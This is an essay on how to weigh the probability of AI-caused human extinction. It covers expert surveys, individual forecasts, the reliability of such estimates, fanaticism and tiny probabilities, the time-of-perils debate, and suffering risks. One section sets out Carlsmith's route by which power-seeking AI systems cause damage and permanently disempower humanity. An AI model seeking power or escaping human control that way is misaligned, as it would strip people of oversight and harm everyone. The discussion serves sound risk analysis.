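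The question in the institute's 2026 panel was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years, not about extinction. The answers depended heavily on the speed of AI progress.

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's estimates. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The figures include sudden extinction, since it would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so they are upper limits on its probability. The slow-progress figure for 2100 is already below the 2.4% threshold before we subtract the catastrophes that humanity would survive.

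Forecasts like these may already allow for precautions that people have yet to take. Some members of the panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. For a researcher choosing a job, p should account for what everyone else is likely to do. A government deciding whether to make those rules can't use the same figure, because it would then treat its own future action as a reason not to act.

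The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring the two sides together. Among its 22 participants, the "concerned" subject experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the "skeptical" group, who were mostly superforecasters.

Even so, both groups' estimates are above the 0.024% threshold, if we treat them as estimates of extinction. The groups could therefore disagree about the probability and still agree that extinction work comes first, provided the two risks are about equally tractable. Rearranging the formula shows how much more tractable the ten-million disaster would have to be for work on it to be better than extinction work.

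| Estimate | Probability | How many times more tractable the lesser harm must be to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.12% | 5 |
| Superforecasters in 2022 | 0.38% | 16 |
| Median AI researcher, newest survey | 10% | 415 |
| Concerned group | 20% | 830 |

Only the second row is an estimate of extinction alone, so the other break-even ratios are too high. Tractability matters as much to the comparison as probability does, and surveys almost never include questions about it.

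### Individual estimates in 2026

Several researchers gave personal estimates in 2026, and these received more attention than the surveys. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger put the probability of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger presented the figure as a personal view and later said the risk from the models then available was low. Hubinger was worried about future systems, because researchers had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

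Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and considered even that absurdly high (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss.

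*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Irving gave no time frame for this. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The 70% figure is conditional, so Williams's overall estimate may be lower.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). That is much stronger than saying extinction is possible, but Christiano gave no number. To compare his claim with a threshold, we would have to decide how large a meaningful risk is and how often a loss of control would end in extinction.

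The numbers in these statements are all well above 2.4%, but they are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed, and that safety team members are overrepresented.

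### How Carlsmith built an estimate

Most of these people gave a number without showing how they had reached it. An influential exception is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what power would let them do.
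2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

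Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5).

The result was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that the estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The probability of each premise must assume that the earlier premises are true. AI systems are unlikely to disempower humanity unless someone can build them, so a person's overall probability for premise (5) already includes their doubts about premise (1). Multiplying it by their probability for premise (1) would count those doubts twice and make the product too low. Mistaking P(E | S) for the overall probability of extinction would make the estimate too high.

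Splitting the estimate up lets critics say which premise they reject, but small changes in the probabilities can still change the product a lot. In an invented example, if each of the six probabilities is 61%, their product is about 5%. If each is raised to 69%, a change that few people could defend with evidence, the product is about 11%. Carlsmith called the original estimate subjective and highly unstable.

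The 5% estimate may be too high for premise (4), because permanent disempowerment need not involve extinction. But the six premises cover only systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives. They leave out other risks, such as a terrorist using an obedient system to design a virus, so the total risk from AI may be higher.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that none of these numbers should guide governments. In a new preface to the essay's 2026 reissue, they write that the estimates have become no more rigorous since 2024. They accept that a 10% chance over a few decades would obviously make extinction a top priority, if anyone could justify the figure. If two people predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten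 years, we would ask for their evidence. But people tend to believe in a risk more readily when it comes with a number, even if the number is a guess.

A forecaster can justify a probability by induction from past cases. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a class always takes some judgement, and it is harder for more unusual events. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

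Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a trusted theory. They can do this for asteroid impacts, because astronomers understand the physics and have records of past impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor think we have no comparable theory of AI.

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, in Homeland Security News Wire, gives another example. In 1942 physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article's main complaint is that once extinction enters a risk calculation, almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. In the threshold formula, a larger L lowers the probability required for the argument to work, but it is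 no reason to believe that the actual probability is higher.

That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's own judgement. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Waiting will do little to test these estimates. Suppose you think it equally likely that the risk over the next decade is 10% and that it is 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, your credence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was likely either way. Forecasters can build a track record on smaller events, such as how soon AI systems acquire particular abilities, but accuracy on those may not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

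Agreement isn't strong evidence either, if everyone is drawing on the same guesses. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed far more closely than human researchers do. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have judged the question independently.

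The usual reply is that we cannot avoid relying on guesses. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts argues that policies are already big bets on guesses about the future, since a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology has to weigh the benefits against the harms. AI Impacts thinks that when there is no good model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses. Carlsmith similarly writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no explicit forecast.

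A foundation that refuses to estimate p still gives extinction some weight when it decides how to spend its budget. Suppose it wants to prevent as much expected loss as possible and faces the choice with the 2.4% threshold. If it spends its whole budget on the lesser harm, it acts as though p were no more than 2.4%, and if it spends everything on extinction, it acts as though p were at least 2.4%.

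This reply is correct, but it does not make anyone's estimate more reliable. We also cannot infer a credence from a choice if the foundation had other reasons for it, such as a promise to a grantee. AI Impacts itself advises treating the forecasts as rough, and often responding with urgent further analysis before acting on the exact numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to public policy. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, and that it can't do so with a speculative probability that reasonable people reject. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. The focus argument is mostly addressed to people choosing how to spend their own time or money. This part of the objection doesn't apply to them, but they still have to decide how much to trust the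 forecasts.

### Ranges of credences

Someone who takes both the estimates and the criticisms seriously may be unwilling to settle on a single number. Many philosophers think this can be reasonable, and represent such a person's opinion by a set of credences, an approach called imprecise probability. For example, an onlooker who cannot choose between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration might adopt the range from 0.12% to 20% for extinction. This differs from having no credence at all, because the range excludes 0.001% and 90%.

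An imprecise credence in extinction doesn't affect the focus argument if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. One of Hanania's readers, discussing the disagreement among researchers, commented that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies. That is right if the threshold is 0.024%, because both figures exceed it, but a threshold of 2.4% falls between them, so they would favour different work.

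To see what happens when a range straddles the threshold, suppose a project could remove either 1% of the risk of the disaster that kills ten million people or 0.01% of the risk of extinction. Reducing the risk of the disaster would save 20,000 lives in expectation.

| Credence in extinction | Expected lives saved by extinction work | Expected lives saved by work on the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1,000 | 20,000 |
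| 2.4% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 166,000 | 20,000 |

On a cautious view, one option is better than another only if every credence in the range favours it. Neither kind of work is then better than the other, and both are permissible. Premise (2) therefore no longer singles out one place to work, so the focus argument's conclusion does not follow.

This does not mean the two are equally good. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it better. But if the project could save 21,000 people from the disaster instead of 20,000, extinction work would still look much worse at 0.12% and much better at 20%, so the onlooker still couldn't say which is better.

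Other rules do favor one option, but which one depends on the rule. One rule favors the option whose lowest expected value across the range is higher. This is work on the disaster, which is expected to save at least 20,000 lives, compared with 1,000 for extinction work. Another rule favors the option whose largest possible shortfall against the other is smaller. This is extinction work, which falls short by at most 19,000 lives, compared with 146,000 for work on the disaster.

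If we average the credences, the answer depends on which average we use. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, which favours extinction work. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%, which favours work on the disaster. Some people use the geometric mean for estimates that differ by large factors, because it gives equal weight to equal ratios. Neither group of forecasters has given a reason to choose one average over the other.

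More evidence could help by narrowing the range. Raising the lower end to 3% would make extinction work the better choice at every credence in the range, and lowering the upper end to 2% would do the same for work on the disaster. Evidence about tractability could also settle the matter, even if nobody's probability of extinction changed. If the disaster were only four times as tractable as extinction, instead of 100 times, the threshold would be about 0.1%, and the whole range would be above it.

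## Very small probabilities of very large losses

The threshold of 0.024% for work on the ten-million disaster is based on only the 8.3 billion people now alive. Extinction would also prevent all future people from existing. Writers on the long-term future discuss possible totals of 10³⁰ people (a 1 followed by thirty zeros), 10⁴⁰ or even 10⁵⁰. If those lives count as much as ours, the threshold falls almost to zero.

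| People whose lives extinction would end or prevent | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| 8.3 billion | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The table assumes that the two risks are equally tractable and that humanity would recover fully from the lesser disaster. Differences in tractability hardly matter at this scale. Even if the lesser disaster were a million times more tractable than extinction, the last threshold would be only 2 × 10⁻³⁸.

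Regularity alone doesn't establish premise (4), but few people would put the probability that AI will cause extinction below one in 10²⁴. Premise (4) therefore seems true on almost any view of AI, and many people suspect that an argument with a premise this easy to satisfy contains a mistake.

### Pascal's mugging

The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, from a 2009 short story by Bostrom. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story. A man in a dark alley claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 10¹⁸ days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁶ that the man is telling the truth, and values the wallet as much as one happy day. The offer has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

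The mugger gave no evidence that he would keep his promise. He only had to learn how likely Pascal thought that was and then promise a large enough reward, and this would have worked for any probability above zero.

Pascal's friend Arnauld suggests allowing for mistakes, since nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal's guesses about which kind he has met carry no information. Whatever he guesses, the average chance that the mugger is honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger offers a reward that would be worth 1.5 days if Pascal's guess were right.

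If Pascal guesses the higher chance, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. This is really worth only 0.75 days, so Pascal should keep the wallet. If he guesses the lower chance, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should pay. Arnauld's remedy therefore protects Pascal from muggers who seem relatively honest, but not from those who seem least honest. It also fails against either kind if they promise enough, because allowing for error only changes how large the reward must be.

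Russell distinguishes these muggers, who choose the stakes to suit the victim, from charitable donors who are honestly trying to estimate how much good a speculative project would do. Donors can still overestimate on average, even if they are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. If the true figure is 10⁻¹⁵ and the estimates 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ are equally likely, the average estimate is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost four times too high. This is a reason to scale down many estimates for long shots, but not to ignore long shots altogether.

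### Fanaticism

Pascal's decision is an instance of fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently great one. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it precisely as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain. Expected-value theory implies this if value has no upper limit, because any V greater than v/ε is large enough.

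In Wilkinson's main example, you can either give $2,000 to a malaria charity that will certainly save one life with it, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. Your gift to the research has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected-value theory favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

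The focus argument is about losses. The corresponding view is that we should accept any certain loss to remove a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. Anyone who defends the argument with 10⁵⁰ future people and a credence of 10⁻⁴⁰ needs a view like this.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why fanaticism is hard to reject. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

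Someone who thinks every swap is an improvement must either accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanatical, or deny that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Everyone else must refuse some swap, no matter how large the devil makes the prize, to avoid a tiny fall in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.

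### Arguments for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that refusing one of the devil's swaps leads to worse problems, though the refusal itself may seem like a minor flaw. Suppose you think that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving people is never better than saving 100 people for certain, however many the chance could save. Is such a chance ever better than saving one person for certain?

If the chance is better than the certainty, suppose we multiply the number of people saved in both options by 100. You now have to say that the chance is no better, although the options still have the same structure and every life still counts equally. If the chance is not better than the certainty, or than any smaller certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no benefit at the lower one is better than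 even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson's other main argument concerns events we cannot affect. Suppose you know nothing about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, and that the value of those lives is part of the total value of the world. Your choice can't change what happened there, so you add the same uncertain amount to both the safe option and the risky one. If that uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the risky option becomes more likely than the safe one to reach any given total. It is then very hard to deny that the risky option is better.

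But suppose you could spend years on archaeology and learn exactly how well life went there. People who reject fanaticism would then say that the risky option is not better, whatever you had learned. They know this in advance, yet until they do the research they have to prefer the risky option. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

Many people find fanaticism too counterintuitive to accept, whatever the arguments for it. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

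### The costs of fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with fanaticism too. One involves the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite and the gamble is better than any prize it could yield. Given two separate gambles of this kind, you would therefore rather have the first than any prize you could win from the second. That would normally show that the first is better, but the two are exactly alike. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every fanatical theory, so fanatical theories that don't use expected values have the same problem.

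Fanaticism also makes infinite value dominate every decision. If a tiny chance of a vast finite good is better than a sure good, a tiny chance of an infinite good must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain infinite value is impossible. Fanatical descendants would probably still devote nearly all their resources to looking for it instead of building an excellent finite world. Their main reason for preventing climate change or extinction would be that survivors might find a way to produce infinite value.

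A further problem affects expected-value theory even if every outcome has a finite value. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* describes the Pasadena game, whose possible outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Adding these numbers in a different order can give any total, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the distant future plausibly supports a probability distribution with the same defect. If so, expected-value theory can't rank any option above any other, so it can't rank extinction work above other work. Wilkinson thinks a stronger theory could restore the comparisons, so this is a problem for premise (2) as it stands but not necessarily for every similar theory.

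### Ways out and what they cost

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this policy, which he calls "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. Monton ignores probabilities below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, whereas the mathematician Émile Borel used a threshold of one in a million.

Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but that we only live once, and nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds of one in a quadrillion. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, so a policy of taking long shots may benefit the world even if any one person's long shots rarely succeed.

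If we ignore outcomes below a probability threshold, what we ignore depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" could be a single outcome with a probability of one half, or trillions of slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold. We could divide extinction from AI into improbable stories in the same way and ignore every one. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by discounting the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes instead. But then a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life.

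Another way out is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that no prize is large enough to make up for a sufficiently small probability. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years comes close enough to the limit, the extra years are worth less than avoiding one second of misery, and the first bet is better, which is very hard to believe.

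A limit on total value also makes the value of our actions depend on events far away. If distant galaxies have already contained enough good lives to bring the world near its limit, then rescuing hundreds of millions of people on Earth from extreme poverty adds almost no value.

The remaining proposal is to keep expected-value theory but dispute the probabilities. The more a mugger promises, the less we should believe him. If our credence in a promise of N days falls at least as fast as 1/N, a larger promise never makes the offer more attractive. This is a good answer to muggers, because they can increase N just by naming a larger number.

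The proposal is much less convincing when the stakes depend on evidence, such as the size of the galaxy, rather than on the word of someone who wants our money. A strict rule of this kind could keep our credence in a future with 10⁵⁰ people at around 10⁻⁵⁰ whatever astronomers and engineers discovered. The proposal also doesn't rule out fanaticism, because it implies only that the chances are smaller than we thought, not that we would be wrong to bet on them if they were as large as we thought.

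Some people would rather put the theory aside. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that the theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can sometimes violate it without being irrational. Someone who puts the theory aside no longer has to choose between fanaticism and timidity, but needs another way to make decisions about enormous stakes. Defenders of the focus argument cannot do this, because premise (2) is part of the theory.

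Being undecided about fanaticism may not avoid it either. Some philosophers treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, and weigh each moral theory by their credence in it. Beckstead and Thomas show that under this approach, with some plausible assumptions, any credence at all in a fanatical theory makes someone's overall preferences fanatical. This is because adding an unlimited scale of value to a limited one gives an unlimited scale, however little weight the unlimited one has. They point out that this could equally be a reason to reject the approach.

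### How much future one averted extinction would save

All this matters only if averting an extinction would secure an enormous future. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that it might not. His starting point is a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The probability of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

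V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that we can remove a fraction f of this century's risk without affecting later risks. Surviving this century gives us its value plus the value of the future after it, and v + V comes to v/r. Our work raises the probability of surviving by fr, so it is worth

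fr × v/r = fv.

Removing this century's risk entirely is worth v, one century of human life, whether that risk is 20% or 0.1%, because the risk r cancels out. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the people we save will probably die out sooner. If our work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a high lasting risk makes it less valuable. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% and only 0.05v when it is 20%.

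In this model, the loss L in the threshold formula is v/r, which equals five centuries of human life when the risk r is 20%. If ten billion people live in each century, L is 50 billion lives, and the threshold for the disaster that kills ten million people falls from 0.024% to about 0.004%. Extinction work could still come first, but counting future generations lowers the threshold by a factor of six rather than forty orders of magnitude.

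Thorstad considers several assumptions that would make averting extinction more valuable. Assuming that later centuries will be better than ours helps surprisingly little. Even if value grew with the square of time, removing a tenth of a 20% risk would be worth less than five times the present century. The best option is to assume that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall sharply and stay low. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the perils end.

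| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying per day. The first faces this risk only for this weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so they should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

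Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far. People who think it is high now usually blame new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Greater wisdom and cooperation might help, but only to a limited extent. If all nations united, a country with 5% of the world's people would have to consider the survival of a population only twenty times larger than its own. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

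In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system that manages every other danger. If one successful transition to advanced AI would make humanity safe for a very long time, averting extinction from AI would be worth far more than the simple model implies. People who rely on this possibility have to defend it as well as their estimate of the risk.

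### Chappell against Thorstad

In 2025 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected to the way Thorstad had drawn a conclusion from these models. Thorstad had written that the time-of-perils hypothesis is probably false, and that high risk may therefore count against the overwhelming importance of preventing extinction. Chappell replied that a hypothesis can be probably false and still dominate an expected-value calculation. Suppose we give 99% credence to a model on which some work has a value of 1, and 1% to a model on which it has a value of a million. The expected value is

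0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.99.

Almost all of this expected value comes from the model we think is 99% likely to be wrong. Raising our credence in the modest model to 99.9% would still leave it at about 1,001. So to establish that the expected stakes are low, a critic has to show that every high-stakes model either has negligible probability or is offset by an opposite possibility.

The same calculation with Thorstad's figures gives a smaller result. If we give 99% credence to a constant risk of 20%, where removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v, and 1% to the most favourable cell in the table, where it is worth 160v, the expected value is about 1.7v. That is seventeen times the value on the constant-risk model, but not astronomical. A much larger result would require a model with lower later risk or a much bigger population, and a reason to give that model 1% credence.

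Thorstad answered in December 2025 that Chappell was using a "nontrivial probability gambit", which means assigning a substantial probability to a strong claim without offering new evidence for it. Anyone can name high-stakes possibilities, such as Thorstad's "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks most strong claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because countless such claims are incompatible with each other and can't all be likely.

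The time-of-perils hypothesis, in the form that gives the largest values, combines several strong claims. Risk is 10–20% this century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give the whole combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. He adds that someone who gets past six separate objections by giving the case a 1% chance of surviving each one has reduced its overall probability to 10⁻¹², if each figure assumes that the case has survived the earlier objections.

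Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said that the 1% was an illustration, and that his point was about how to combine models, not which credence to adopt. He also thought that the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols, and that people who find the time of perils credible bear no special burden of proof. Another participant argued that the two should be treated differently because people generally want to avoid disasters and will probably keep trying to, whereas hardly anyone wants compulsory carols.

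A different critic objected to choosing weights for models without considering how large their predictions are. Suppose we ask seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance, and 60% choose the 2nd, 20% the 20th and 20% the 200th. Averaging their answers gives a power of 45.2, when the right answer is 2. Even if we cut the weight of each wrong answer to 3.3%, the average is still about 9.2. An extreme model can ruin an average even at a weight that seems cautious, such as 1%.

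Chappell is right that "probably false" does not imply "negligible", and Thorstad's original conclusion needed the stronger claim. But Chappell's result depends on a 1% credence in the high-stakes model, and nothing in the argument supports that figure. With a credence of one in ten billion, the expected value would be about 1.0001 instead of 10,000.99. Defenders of the focus argument who rely on future generations therefore need evidence that preventing extinction would lead to a long and populous future.

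### When the argument for a tiny estimate may be wrong

Critics who put a probability at one in a billion have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

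Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, we think the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

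The chance of a mistake could easily be one in a thousand or higher. Physicists who assessed whether a particle collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth put one such risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. An error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of containing an error. The argument did contain an error, because the physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Nobody noticed this until the collider had been running for five years.

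The correction can be large for tiny estimates but is small for moderate ones. In an example from Ord and colleagues, it changes 10% to 10.001%. It lowers very high estimates for the same reason that it raises very low ones. So someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a billion should ask how likely their argument is to be wrong, and will probably end up with a much higher figure. An estimate of 10% may be wrong in either direction.

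A critic might object that this method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for either dropping the pencil or not dropping it to destroy the world, so the two seem equally dangerous and the risks cancel.

The formula also applies to the dispute about the time of perils. Thorstad's reasons for doubting the hypothesis might be flawed, which limits how low a credence they can support. But a flaw in them would not by itself make the hypothesis likely, because the second term also contains P(X | not A). For something like the time of carols, that probability stays tiny even if every argument against it fails.

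### The risk and one person's effect on it

The probability of extinction from AI does not itself look tiny on current estimates. Even the sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration gave 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. That is more than a thousand times the one-in-a-million risk of dying from cycling 35 miles, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet against that smaller risk.

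But premise (2) concerns what work can prevent, and the probability that a given piece of work averts extinction is rp, not p, which can be very small even when p is large. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If every dollar contributes equally, a gift of $2,000 has a 2 in 100 billion chance of doing so, which is small enough for Borel to ignore but not for Monton.

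If the catastrophe is extinction and only people now alive count, the $1 billion would save 83,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that a malaria charity prevents a young child's death for about $3,710. At the lower bound that Greaves and MacAskill suggest, mosquito nets therefore save roughly three times as many living people per dollar. A donor who still prefers the AI work must think the money would achieve more than the lower bound, or count future generations. A donor who counts future generations is relying on a very small probability of a very large benefit, even if extinction itself is fairly likely.

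Whether the probability counts as tiny also depends on whether we consider one person's work or everyone's. Suppose that 10,000 researchers together would cut the probability of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each accounts for a one-in-a-million reduction, which is worth 8,300 lives in expectation. If they all ignored probabilities below 1 in 100,000, none of them would do the work, and humanity would lose a 1% chance of saving 8.3 billion people. People who want to ignore tiny probabilities could avoid this result by applying their threshold to the whole group's effort. The researchers' work would then easily pass, without any appeal to fanaticism or to people not yet born.

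## Whether extinction is the worst possible outcome

Many of us would prefer a world without people, which contains no human suffering, to one in which vast numbers of beings suffer horribly forever. Premise (3) is therefore open to doubt, although it looks like the safest part of the focus argument because it is hard to think of anything worse than the death of everyone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that discussions of humanity's future often consider only extinction and utopia, although humanity could survive into a future that is nothing like a utopia.

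### Suffering on an astronomical scale

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. In *S-risks*, a 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Max Daniel compares risks by their scope, or how many individuals they affect, and their severity for each individual. A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people, and being tortured for the rest of your life is arguably worse than dying in a crash. Extinction would affect all future generations and remove everything valuable, whereas the outcome of an s-risk could affect sentient life throughout the universe and would add something bad in itself.

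Daniel illustrates how severe an s-risk could be with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, refuses to run a smart home. An operator speeds up time for her, so she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. An s-risk might subject an enormous population of digital minds to something like this. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer.

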